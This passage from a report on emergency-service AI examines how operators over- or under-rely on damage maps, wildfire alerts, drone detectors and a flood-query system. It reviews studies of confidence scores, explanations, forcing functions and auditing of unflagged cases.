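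The building outlines at Dekle Beach also didn't line up with the image, so the model was partly classifying lawns and roads. When the researchers moved the outlines of 46 buildings by hand, 39.1% of the labels changed. The two percentages match 38 and 18 of those 46 buildings, all in one small community, and could be quite different elsewhere. The total of 415 labels also appears to include Dekle Beach. If so, managers received fewer than 415.

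A reviewer looking at the image can see a building outline lying across a road, or a "no damage" label on a collapsed roof. A house missing from the outline database is much harder to notice because it gets no label. Floodwater that entered a house and drained away may leave no sign visible from above.

After Debby, managers asked for spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses, because few of them could use specialist map files and the one mapping expert at the operations centre was overloaded. That made the results usable, but a spreadsheet row with an address and a damage class doesn't show the building, so managers may have had even less to check the results against. When the researchers trained 91 disaster practitioners, the group asked only one question about how well the model performed.

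The training was meant to prepare agencies for the 2025 hurricane season. No account of a later deployment seems to have appeared.

### When people disagree about the damage

People who label images by hand also disagree, which limits what a reviewer can correct. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after three hurricanes. Human labellers used the same damage scale for both, but the labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings. The satellite labels usually showed less damage. Of the buildings labelled "major damage" in the drone images, satellite labellers put more than twice as many in the two milder classes as in "major damage".

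Drone images are much sharper than satellite images, so labels based on them are probably more accurate, but the researchers had no ground inspections to confirm this. An analyst who checks a satellite-based damage map against the same satellite image could therefore approve a wrong label even after looking carefully.

After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, assessed damage from drone images, without AI, instead of inspecting buildings on the ground. According to a National Academies report that Manzini and colleagues cite, mistaken labels led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired, and the agencies involved stopped using virtual inspections. A damage map is good enough for deciding which street a team should visit first, but an inspector should visit a house before anyone orders its demolition.

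### Wildfire cameras

Smoke is easier to check than a damaged roof because it keeps moving and a second camera can often capture it from another side. ALERTCalifornia, the University of California San Diego's camera network, has cameras on towers and mountaintops across the state. Each camera turns a full circle every two minutes and takes 12 photographs per turn, according to FireRescue1. Software scans the horizon for changes and sends alerts to the command centres of Cal Fire, the state fire agency.

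USC Story Space's *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection* describes how staff see a red rectangle around the suspected smoke, with a confidence percentage. They can watch the live picture and use other cameras to locate it. If they confirm the smoke, the system notifies officers in the area. One battalion chief woke just before 3 a.m. to a text message that "an ALERTCalifornia anomaly has been confirmed in your area of interest", according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *ICYMI* (2023). This check can rule out fog, cloud and dust, but it can't find a fire behind a ridge or faint smoke that never triggered an alert.

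Cal Fire seems to have published only one figure that bears on false alarms. In nearly two months of testing in 2023, the software alerted the agency to 128 incidents before anyone called 911, and 77 of them (60%) were confirmed fires, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported. The share for all alerts was probably higher, because an alert that follows a 911 call is likely to be real. The figure is three years old, and its accuracy may have changed as Cal Fire extended the software from six command centres to all 21.

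Later figures count successful detections. In 2024 the system detected 1,668 fires, including 636 (38%) before any 911 call. A Cal Fire official told SecurityInfoWatch that it alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before a call. The increase doesn't show that the software became more sensitive, because the number of fires changes from year to year and the network has been growing. According to StateScoop, 915 of the network's 1,260 cameras now have the AI software, so a person still has to notice any fire seen only by one of the others.

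None of these figures includes the fires that the software missed. The 915 cameras take about 7.9 million photographs a day, too many for anyone to search the unflagged ones for fires. An easier way to estimate the number of missed fires would be to use 911 calls. Cal Fire could list the fires that callers reported first, keep those within view of an AI camera, and count how many the software never flagged. This count would leave out only the fires that both the callers and the software missed.

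### Boxes in a drone search

In June 2026, Fire and Rescue NSW used a drone with AI detection to find two hikers missing in Australia's Snowy Mountains (Fire and Rescue NSW, 2026). The software gives each object in the drone's camera feeds a probability of being a person. The inspector who oversaw the search gave the example of an object with a 35% chance of being human (DroneXL, 2026). The agency sets the threshold low so that the software alerts the pilot to doubtful cases, and the pilot then flies over and checks them with a thermal camera. The hikers were also waving a red phone light, which an unconscious person couldn't do. The agency has published no detection rate or count of false alarms.

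Flying closer is a good way to rule out a warm rock or an animal. A low threshold also catches people the software scored as doubtful, but not those it barely detects. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of detector on drone images altered to simulate bad conditions. In low light, none of them found anyone at any threshold. The Australian drone had an infrared camera, so that result may not apply to it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found that a standard detector marked 54.5% of the people in its test images. In their own drone footage, it rarely found a person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes, and an injured hiker might well look like that.

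Software can also discard a possible sighting before anyone sees it. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a simulated search with several drones, in which a drone that makes a low-confidence detection scans the spot again. If its confidence stays low, it drops the detection and the operator never sees it. This spares the operator many false alarms, but the operator cannot correct a wrong dismissal.

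Searching without software isn't a good alternative for large areas. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) estimates that a person takes 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres filmed from 30 metres up, while a model takes less than a tenth of a second. At that rate, a person would need two hours without a break to scan one square kilometre. People also missed more as distance increased or as branches hid more of the body.

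Boxes around likely targets help people search images. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) had 90 online participants look for a fast-food restaurant in satellite photographs. Some images had red boxes wherever a classifier put the probability of a restaurant above 50%, and others had red shading that grew stronger with the probability.

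| | Restaurants found | Time spent on images without one |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 43.9% | 9.4 seconds |
| Boxes | 62.8% | 9.6 seconds |
| Graded shading | 70.7% | 11.3 seconds |

The classifier scored about a quarter of the restaurants below the threshold, so they got no box. Participants found these restaurants about as often when there were boxes elsewhere in the image as when there were no marks, which surprised the researchers. Shading helped participants find even these restaurants, because a weak score still produced a faint tint.

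Kneusel and Mozer had expected boxes to do harm because of earlier work on medical images. In a study by Alberdi and colleagues, marking the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing. Drew and colleagues tracked people's eyes during a laboratory search and found that people looked at a smaller area when marks were present. They got better at detecting marked targets but worse at detecting unmarked ones. Zheng and colleagues found little effect when the marks appeared only after a radiologist had made a first reading.

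The restaurant experiment may have understated the danger. The instructions warned that the restaurant might lie outside every box, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong click, so a false box delayed a participant by a second or two. Drone pilots have no buzzer to alert them to a mistake. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) used a harder test in which people looked for a routine target while a rarer, more important one might also be present. Cues sped up the search, but people followed wrong cues. They also tended to miss the important target when no cue pointed to it, though Warden describes this result as only a trend.

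Shading also looks less practical in a real search than in the experiment. Two thirds of the experiment's images contained a restaurant, while almost every frame from a search drone is empty. At an extra 1.9 seconds per empty frame, shading would add more than five hours over 10,000 frames. Boxes may be better for a first pass while the missing person is likely to be alive, with shading used for a second pass if the first finds nobody.

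### Auditing what the software did not flag

Checking the buildings that the software flags as damaged shows an analyst how often the flags are wrong. If 70 of 90 flagged buildings turn out to be damaged, the software's positive predictive value is 78%, but those 70 could be nearly all the damaged buildings in town or fewer than half. Each confirmed flag also makes the software look more reliable, while analysts don't learn about a damaged building it missed until a resident or a ground team reports it.

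A random sample of unflagged items can fill this gap. Suppose that a storm has hit 1,000 buildings and seriously damaged 100 of them. The software flags 90 buildings, of which 70 are seriously damaged, so the other 30 seriously damaged buildings are among the 910 it didn't flag. Suppose also that the analyst takes 30 seconds per building and always judges correctly.

| | Flagged only | Flagged plus one in five unflagged | Every building |
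|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings checked | 90 | 272 | 1,000 |
| Time | 45 minutes | 2 hours 16 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Damaged buildings found | 70 | about 76 | 100 |
| Estimate of damage the software missed | None | About 30 | Exactly 30 |

The sample of 182 would typically include six damaged buildings. Since the sample covers a fifth of the unflagged buildings, the analyst can multiply by five and estimate that the software missed 30. This estimate is rough, because finding six is consistent with anything from about 13 missed buildings to about 60. Even if the sample contained no damaged buildings, the software could still have missed a dozen.

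Checking the sample shows whether the map is safe to use, which justifies the extra hour and a half even though it finds only six damaged buildings. If the analyst learns that the software probably missed around 30 buildings, they can lower the threshold, look for misaligned outlines or warn the incident commander not to treat unmarked streets as clear.

The analyst could find more damaged buildings by first checking those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there are 110 of these, including 20 of the 30 damaged buildings the software missed. Checking all 110, plus 72 chosen at random from the other 800 unflagged buildings, takes the same time as the original sample and finds about 21 damaged buildings instead of six. The random checks are still necessary because the software may have given some wrecked buildings a very low score, but checking only 72 gives a much weaker estimate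 of how many.

An audit also needs better evidence than the original review had. Seeing the software's label first may influence the analyst's judgement, and looking at the same image again won't reveal damage that isn't visible from above. Sending a ground team to even 20 of the sampled buildings would test both the software's labels and the analyst's judgements.

Random samples work badly when there is only one target. If a single unflagged frame shows the missing hiker, a check of 5% of the unflagged frames has about a 5% chance of including it. Searchers can instead test the software on people whose positions they know. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* describes how researchers ran two detection systems on 98.9 gigabytes of drone images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, who went missing in Japan. One system marked rocks and tree limbs as people but failed to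 mark members of the search team. A search team could run this check on purpose by having a colleague in dull clothing lie down under the trees before the drone's first pass.

### Combining several reviewers' labels

When one reviewer isn't reliable enough, a team can have three people label each building separately and take the majority answer. For a yes-or-no judgement, if each person is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. At 30 seconds per label, 1,000 buildings then take 25 hours of work instead of eight hours and 20 minutes. Calling in the third person only when the first two disagree, which happens for 18% of the buildings, cuts this to about 18 hours with the same accuracy. With four degrees of damage, three reviewers can give three different answers, so the team has to take the middle one or discuss the case.

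In practice, reviewers' errors are related because they look at the same blurred image. A second person may also check less carefully. In Skitka's flight simulator study, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Extra reviewers therefore help less than they would if their errors were independent, and they help most when they work separately or use different images.

Manzini and colleagues used a slower method for the satellite labels in their comparison. One person labelled each section of the image and another reviewed it, rejecting or editing 41.3% of the sections. A committee of at least two researchers then discussed every label and changed 23.9% of them. A final inspection changed 0.8%. By then, labels for different satellite images of the same building disagreed 7.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of the original labellers' consistency because the committee had viewed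 those images side by side.

That method gives every label at least four looks. At 30 seconds a look, labeling the 415 buildings in Florida this way would have taken almost 14 hours of work, compared with 18 minutes for the model. That much time is reasonable for data that will train or test a model, but too long for the first day of a disaster, when most teams have time for a second opinion only on doubtful cases.

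The rule for combining labels should also depend on which error is worse. In a search for a missing person, the pilot should check a spot if any reviewer marks it. If two reviewers each notice 70% of visible people and their misses are independent, together they notice 91%, but the pilot also has to check both reviewers' false alarms. A decision to demolish a house should require all reviewers to agree, and if any of them has doubts, an inspector should visit.

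## How confidence scores, explanations and forced pauses affect over-reliance

Extra reviewers add hours of work, so most attempts to reduce over-reliance change what a single operator sees. The software can display how likely its advice is to be right, explain it, or withhold it until the operator has thought about the case. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on paid online participants rather than emergency staff. A design that stops people from following wrong advice often makes them reject right advice too.

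### Confidence scores

A confidence score adds a number, colour or phrase to the advice, such as "70% likely to be cardiac arrest". Operators can read it in a second or two, and it should let them save their checking for doubtful cases.

This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the advice is right. For example, a quarter of the alerts with a score of 25% should be real. The table uses invented numbers for 300 cardiac arrest alerts, of which about 18% are real, as in Copenhagen.

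| Alerts | Real arrests | Calibrated score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 60 | 15 | 25% | 75% |
| 40 | 28 | 70% | 95% |

Under the earlier assumptions about a 30-second check, checking is worthwhile only when fewer than about one alert in ten is real. A dispatcher with calibrated scores should therefore check the 200 alerts marked 5% and act immediately on the other 100. With the overconfident scores, every alert would seem worth acting on immediately.

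Besides being calibrated, confidence scores have to separate likely arrests from unlikely ones. Software that put "18%" on every alert would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the dispatcher decide which alerts to check.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from a language model. The model's raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them using reviews with known answers. The AI was then right on 24 of the 25 reviews with the highest scores and 18 of the other 25. People working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and score reached 89%. Accepting the AI's answer on the high-scoring half and judging the rest unaided would also give 89%, assuming people working alone were equally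 accurate on both halves.

Nobody in that experiment saw the AI's answers without the scores, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made a similar comparison in *To Trust or to Think*. The AI's suggestions came with explanations, and they added a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. They found no significant difference.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a more favourable result from testing six interface designs on 108 people choosing meals for diabetes management. Participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one of the six designs. When shown only the suggestion, they were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. They changed 94 of 203 initially correct answers (46%) to incorrect ones when the AI was wrong, and 200 of 481 initially incorrect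 answers (42%) to correct ones when it was right.

Showing participants both the AI's confidence level and their own raised accuracy significantly. But only 18 participants used each design, and Chen and colleagues mainly compared their answers with the same participants' earlier ones, so seeing the question a third time may have contributed to the improvement. Average accuracy was about 74% with confidence levels and 71% with text explanations, while the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time. The paper gives contradictory accounts of whether text explanations, visual explanations and AI-generated questions improved accuracy, so we can't use it to rank the six designs.

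Operators may not use even a well-calibrated score, because a low score justifies an override only if they would do better themselves, and they rarely know their own chance of being right. In the Swedish trial, even the orange recommendations were right more often than dispatchers' unaided choices. Operators also can't tell which evidence the score already includes. A dispatcher who hears gasping and sees "25%" doesn't know whether the software counted the gasping. Linking each score to an action, such as "ask the caller to watch the patient's chest", might help more than a precise percentage, but these experiments didn't test that.

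### Explanations

An explanation might highlight the words that led to an alert or give a reason in a sentence or two, in the hope that operators will recognize bad advice when the reason for it is bad. Two 15-word sentences take about eight seconds to read, and the operator still has to judge whether the reason is sound.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people were 88% accurate when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, compared with 89% with the AI's confidence score alone. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. With beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

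The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less. The language model in these experiments got only 65% of the law questions right. That figure is outdated, but stronger models don't remove the problem, because a more persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject.

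Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. They think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than solving the task from scratch. They tested this using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

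The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones, which people could solve more easily themselves. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because participants had to trace them step by step. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw that version, each with about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate may be above zero. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze also reduced over-reliance compared with a bonus of one cent, which supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward.

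Explanations work unusually well in these mazes because a path that crosses a wall proves the suggestion wrong. A damage map that shows building outlines on the image is almost as easy to check, because the operator can see which outlines are misplaced. Many other explanations are harder to refute.

### A reason for the cardiac arrest alert

*To explain or not to explain?* considers what would change if the Copenhagen alert highlighted the words that most influenced it. The alert showed neither a reason nor a confidence level. The paper is a reasoned analysis, not an experiment, and two of its authors had initiated the tool.

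Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that highlighting "snoring" and "won't wake up" in an alert would make the dispatcher more likely to accept it, whether it was true or false. That might help with the cardiac arrests that dispatchers miss, but alerts that contradicted dispatchers were nearly always wrong.

The maze experiments suggest a benefit too, because reading two highlighted phrases is much quicker than going back over the call. But the dispatcher can't tell from the phrases whether the alert is right, since a patient who snores and won't wake may be drunk or in cardiac arrest. The phrases can show the dispatcher what to ask next. They can also expose a transcription error. If the highlighted phrase is "not breathing" and the caller said "now breathing", the dispatcher can reject the alert without asking another question.

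The software's neural network is too complex to read directly, so a second algorithm would have to estimate which words led to an alert. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that such estimates can misrepresent the model. If the highlighting picked out an irrelevant word, a dispatcher might reject a correct alert.

The paper argues that without an explanation dispatchers can only comply with an alert or refuse it, so the tool doesn't really support their decision. That seems too strong, because the paper also describes a protocol in which the dispatcher responds to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The trial report doesn't mention this step, but if dispatchers could ask again, they could test an alert without knowing what had triggered it.

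### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also interrupt the decision, as medicine and aviation have long done with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tried three of them with AI advice. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them revise. Another showed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The third showed the suggestion only if the person clicked a button, much as dispatchers in the Swedish trial had to request the ranking.

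The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table gives the share of correct choices. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
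| AI right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if the advice appeared immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because the forcing designs also made people reject more correct advice. Both groups did better than people without AI but worse than the AI alone. For an emergency service, the forcing designs could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

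People tended to handle the AI's mistakes worst when using the designs they liked and trusted most, so staff preference is a bad basis for choosing a screen. The forcing designs also seemed to help some people more than others. Only participants who enjoy mental effort improved significantly when the AI was wrong on the full task, which included finding the best replacement. On the simpler task of identifying the ingredient, they and the other participants improved by similar amounts.

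Unlike the 30-second wait, deciding before seeing the advice adds a varying amount of time. In the timed alien experiment described earlier, it added 14 seconds per case. It cut the share of flawed advice that people followed by 15 percentage points, but raised their score by only two. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues that found no difference in time between answering before and after seeing the advice. They also cite it when noting that experts may pay less attention to advice after putting effort into their own answer.

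Withholding advice on some cases can also increase over-reliance. Swaroop and colleagues found that, with no time limit, people who received advice on only some cases relied more on flawed advice shown before they made their own decision than people who received advice on every case did. The effect disappeared under time pressure. A centre that switches its software off for some calls to keep staff in practice might therefore make them less careful on the others.

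Forcing designs don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

### Asking for reasons against the advice

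An interface can prompt the operator to give a reason the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes a similar technique in medicine, where doctors have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two related tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters", to make operators question a recommendation. In philosophy, a defeater is a fact that undermines a belief. Before approving a machine-drafted evacuation plan, an incident commander might have to name one thing that would close the main road.

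The closest evidence among the experiments described here comes from a version of Bansal and colleagues' interface that supplied the counter-argument by highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer as well as the first when the AI's score was low. People then agreed with low-scoring answers less often. But doubting the AI helps only if the person can find the right answer instead, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

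Typing even a short reason would probably take 20 seconds or more. If the prompt appeared for every case, staff might also learn to paste the same sentence each time.

### People and AI together, across hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to either result.

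People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 55% for people, 73% for the AI, and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The Swedish trial, where the ranking alone did best, fits this pattern.

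Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Its averages are similar, with g = 0.53 for people working with AI compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. Better models have evidently not closed that second gap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone.

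Unlike the earlier analysis, *AutoAnalysis* links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors, because anything that makes people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right will raise their accuracy. The link could also come from other differences between the experiments. In addition, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

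*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2024 data and offered another possible reason for the disappointing average. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Explanations with this feedback were associated with a gain over the better partner (g = 0.30, though the plausible range includes zero), while explanations without it were associated with a loss (g = −0.31). The suggested reason is that people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

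No experiment in the reanalysis varied the feedback, so the evidence is correlational. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every review, but explanations added nothing to the score. Even if explanations need feedback to help, a better explanation won't provide that feedback to a call taker who never hears what the paramedics found.

### Training people on the system's failures

Training can show staff where the software fails before they rely on it. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people running a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but their checks were still incomplete.

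Brief exposure to an AI's errors may do little to prevent over-reliance. In the maze experiments, the AI was wrong on one in five practice mazes and participants learned the right answer each time, yet they still over-relied on it in the largest mazes when they saw only its suggestion. Unlike failure training, Dratsch's mammogram study began with successes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were always right, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The early successes may have contributed to the steep fall in accuracy, but the study had no comparison group without them. A vendor's demonstration that includes only successful calls could have the same effect on dispatchers.

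Telling staff only that the software makes mistakes risks replacing over-reliance with under-reliance. In the earlier experiment, people who saw the software's weaknesses first later underrated it. Training on specific weaknesses seems more promising. Rieger and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI on a simulated control task. Dispatchers could practise on the kinds of call that Copenhagen's software tended to miss, such as those with a language barrier.

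It is unclear how long the effects of such training last. The typical study in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis was a single session of about 30 cases, which is too short to show whether a dispatcher will still be checking the software's output six months later. Every update can also change where the software fails, so a service would need to repeat the training even if staff remembered all of it.

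### Ten seconds, ten minutes or several hours

The table sorts the designs by the time available for a decision.

| Time available | Example | Designs that fit | Designs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | Cardiac arrest alert | Two or three confidence levels, each with an action; the phrase behind the alert | A forced wait; typed reasons |
| Ten minutes | Where to send the only repair crew | Deciding before seeing the advice; evidence for the second-best option | A long explanation that nobody can check |
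| Several hours | Damage map or evacuation plan | A separate human assessment of part of the work; written reasons against | A single score for the whole map or plan |

Most of this sorting is inference. In the experiments that reported times, decisions took from about 17 seconds for a task involving a review to 86 seconds for one involving an alien. The ten-second row is based partly on which methods fit in that time. A 30-second wait is too long, and so is deciding first, which added 14 seconds under time pressure. None of these experiments tested highlighted phrases on live emergency calls, so that recommendation depends on how quickly a dispatcher can read them while listening.

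An extra 14 or 30 seconds adds little time to a ten-minute decision, but the benefit may also be smaller than in the experiments. A coordinator with ten minutes might form an independent view without a forced pause, or might accept the software's plan immediately and spend the time on something else.

When analysts have several hours, spending 20 seconds typing a reason hardly delays a single decision, but doing so for each of 415 buildings adds more than two hours. It would make more sense to ask for reasons only on a random sample and on the buildings where a mistake would do most harm. Even if the prompt makes an analyst think about the first building, the analyst may answer it automatically by the four-hundredth, and a 30-case experiment wouldn't detect that.

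## Interfaces that let the operator and the system question each other

When an interface uses confidence scores, explanations or forced pauses, its designer decides in advance what the operator will see. A two-way query interface is more flexible and allows three kinds of exchange. A flood planner can ask the system how badly a district was hit and get an answer with its sources. A call-taking system can ask whether a suspected stroke patient takes any medication, a question the Oslo dispatchers often left out. A coordinator can tell a routing system that a bridge is down and get new routes.

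Dialogue between the operator and the system could reduce over-reliance by showing what evidence the system has and which facts are missing, which a score alone does not show. It could also increase over-reliance, because fluent answers persuade people.

### Asking the AI to explain itself

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 online participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first answered alone, then saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts counted most or what would have reversed the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations from scripted chatbots, one of which steered people back to the facts they had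 used in their first answer. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4.

| | Accuracy | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that raised the person's own reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 minutes |
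| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 minutes |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. But people who could ask for explanations gave up correct answers much more often, and those with the GPT-4 assistant did so significantly more than those with the dashboard. The AI was wrong on only about three of the ten loans, so each person had few chances to stick with a correct answer when the AI disagreed, but with about 61 people in each group, the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

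According to the paper's abstract, the chatbot improved people's understanding of the AI, but the statistical tests found no significant improvement. People with the GPT-4 assistant were worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying which facts had driven the prediction. He and colleagues suspect that the conversations made people feel they understood the AI better than they did. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

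The GPT-4 assistant also added 40 minutes to ten decisions, or about four minutes each. Some of that time was required because participants had to view at least two explanations per loan, and some was probably spent waiting for the model. A current model would answer faster, but its explanations might be more persuasive.

In this experiment, people could ask only about the AI's reasoning, so no answer could reveal a new fact about the applicant, such as a second income. In an emergency, questions can bring in new evidence, as when an operator searches flood reports. The experiment therefore gives less reason to avoid such searches than to avoid a chat interface that explains a cardiac arrest alert's score.

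### Asking what happened in a flooded district

CrisiSense-RAG is a system for searching flood reports. The last three letters stand for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the best matches. Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026), in *CrisiSense-RAG*, tested it on data from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. It works in six steps:

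1. **Question.** The user types a request in ordinary language, and a language model extracts the ZIP code (a US postal district) and the dates. If the user leaves one out, the field stays empty.
2. **Text search.** The software searches 458,453 tweets and 26,107 reports to 311, Houston's line for city services. One search looks for similar meaning and another for exact words.
3. **Other data.** It adds aerial photographs of the ZIP code, rainfall from the nearest gauges and federal records of losses in earlier disasters.
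4. **Separate readings.** A language model estimates flooding and damage from the text, then makes separate estimates from the photographs.
5. **Combination.** A fixed rule merges the estimates and always gives the text more weight when judging how far the flood spread.
6. **Answer.** The user gets the share of the area flooded, the average damage per building, a list of affected roads, a confidence figure and the identification number of every tweet, call and photograph cited.

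To merge the two text searches, the software gives each report a score:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank in one search) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the other)

A report ranked third in both searches scores 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for one ranked first in one search and tenth in the other. The formula therefore favours reports that rank high in both searches. Another model then re-sorts the top 20.

The rule gives the text more weight because the photographs date from 31 August, three or four days after the flood peaked. A street that looks dry in a photograph may have flooded earlier, so the rule ignores photographs without visible flooding when the text describes a flood.

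Xiao and colleagues compared estimates from four language models with flood and damage records for up to 110 ZIP codes. The average error ranged from 8.9 to 19.6 percentage points for flooded area and from 10.1 to 14.5 for building damage. An error of nine points might be acceptable for deciding which districts to visit first, but an error of 20 could easily put them in the wrong order.

GPT-5-mini had the smallest error for flooding and the largest for damage. Adding photographs roughly halved its flooding error, from 17.5 to 8.9 points. But the published averages imply that the photographs also raised its damage error from about 11 to 14.5 points, so a planner can't assume that an answer is better because it uses more kinds of evidence.

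### True reports and a wrong answer

In ZIP code 77026, the system estimated that 35% of the area had flooded, when the true figure was 72%. Many reports were about closed highways, and the model didn't infer how far the water had spread into the neighbourhoods beyond them. In 77056, it estimated 70% when the true figure was 38%. Residents had posted vivid descriptions of an overflowing bayou and a road that looked like a river, and the model applied those descriptions to the whole district, including its higher ground.

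The model's instructions probably encourage this kind of over-generalisation. They require it to count general reports of flooding around Houston as evidence for every ZIP code in the county. About 40% of the tweets the system retrieved named no street or neighbourhood. This rule suited Harvey, which flooded most of the area, but it could badly mislead planners after a storm that hit only one side of a city.

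Xiao and colleagues also warn that reports contradicting the general picture can mislead the system. One tweet in the Harvey data reads "water didn't settle here". That may be true of only one street in a flooded district, or it may be the only report from an area that escaped the flood.

Source links help an operator catch an invented report, but in both failures the cited reports may well have been true. The operator would have had to ask about streets nobody had mentioned. A ready-made question such as "Which parts of this district have no reports?" might help more than an empty chat box, because the operator doesn't have to think of it.

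The paper recommends a manual review when an estimate rests on little evidence or when the sources disagree. Neither test would have distinguished these two errors from an estimate for another ZIP code, which was off by only 0.4 points. All three estimates used 20 tweets, three rain gauges and six photographs, and in all three the image analysis failed and returned 0%. The confidence figure doesn't solve the problem either, because the language model supplies it and nobody has calibrated it.

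Even after opening every linked source, an operator can't always work out where the final number came from. In one of the paper's successful examples, the estimates were 35% flooding from the text and 60% from the photographs. The system's answer of 45.1% matched the official figure exactly, but the published rule can't produce more than 42.5% from those two estimates.

This test measured how accurate CrisiSense-RAG's answers were for one past hurricane. Nobody used the system to make decisions, so the results don't show whether emergency managers would notice the wrong answers.

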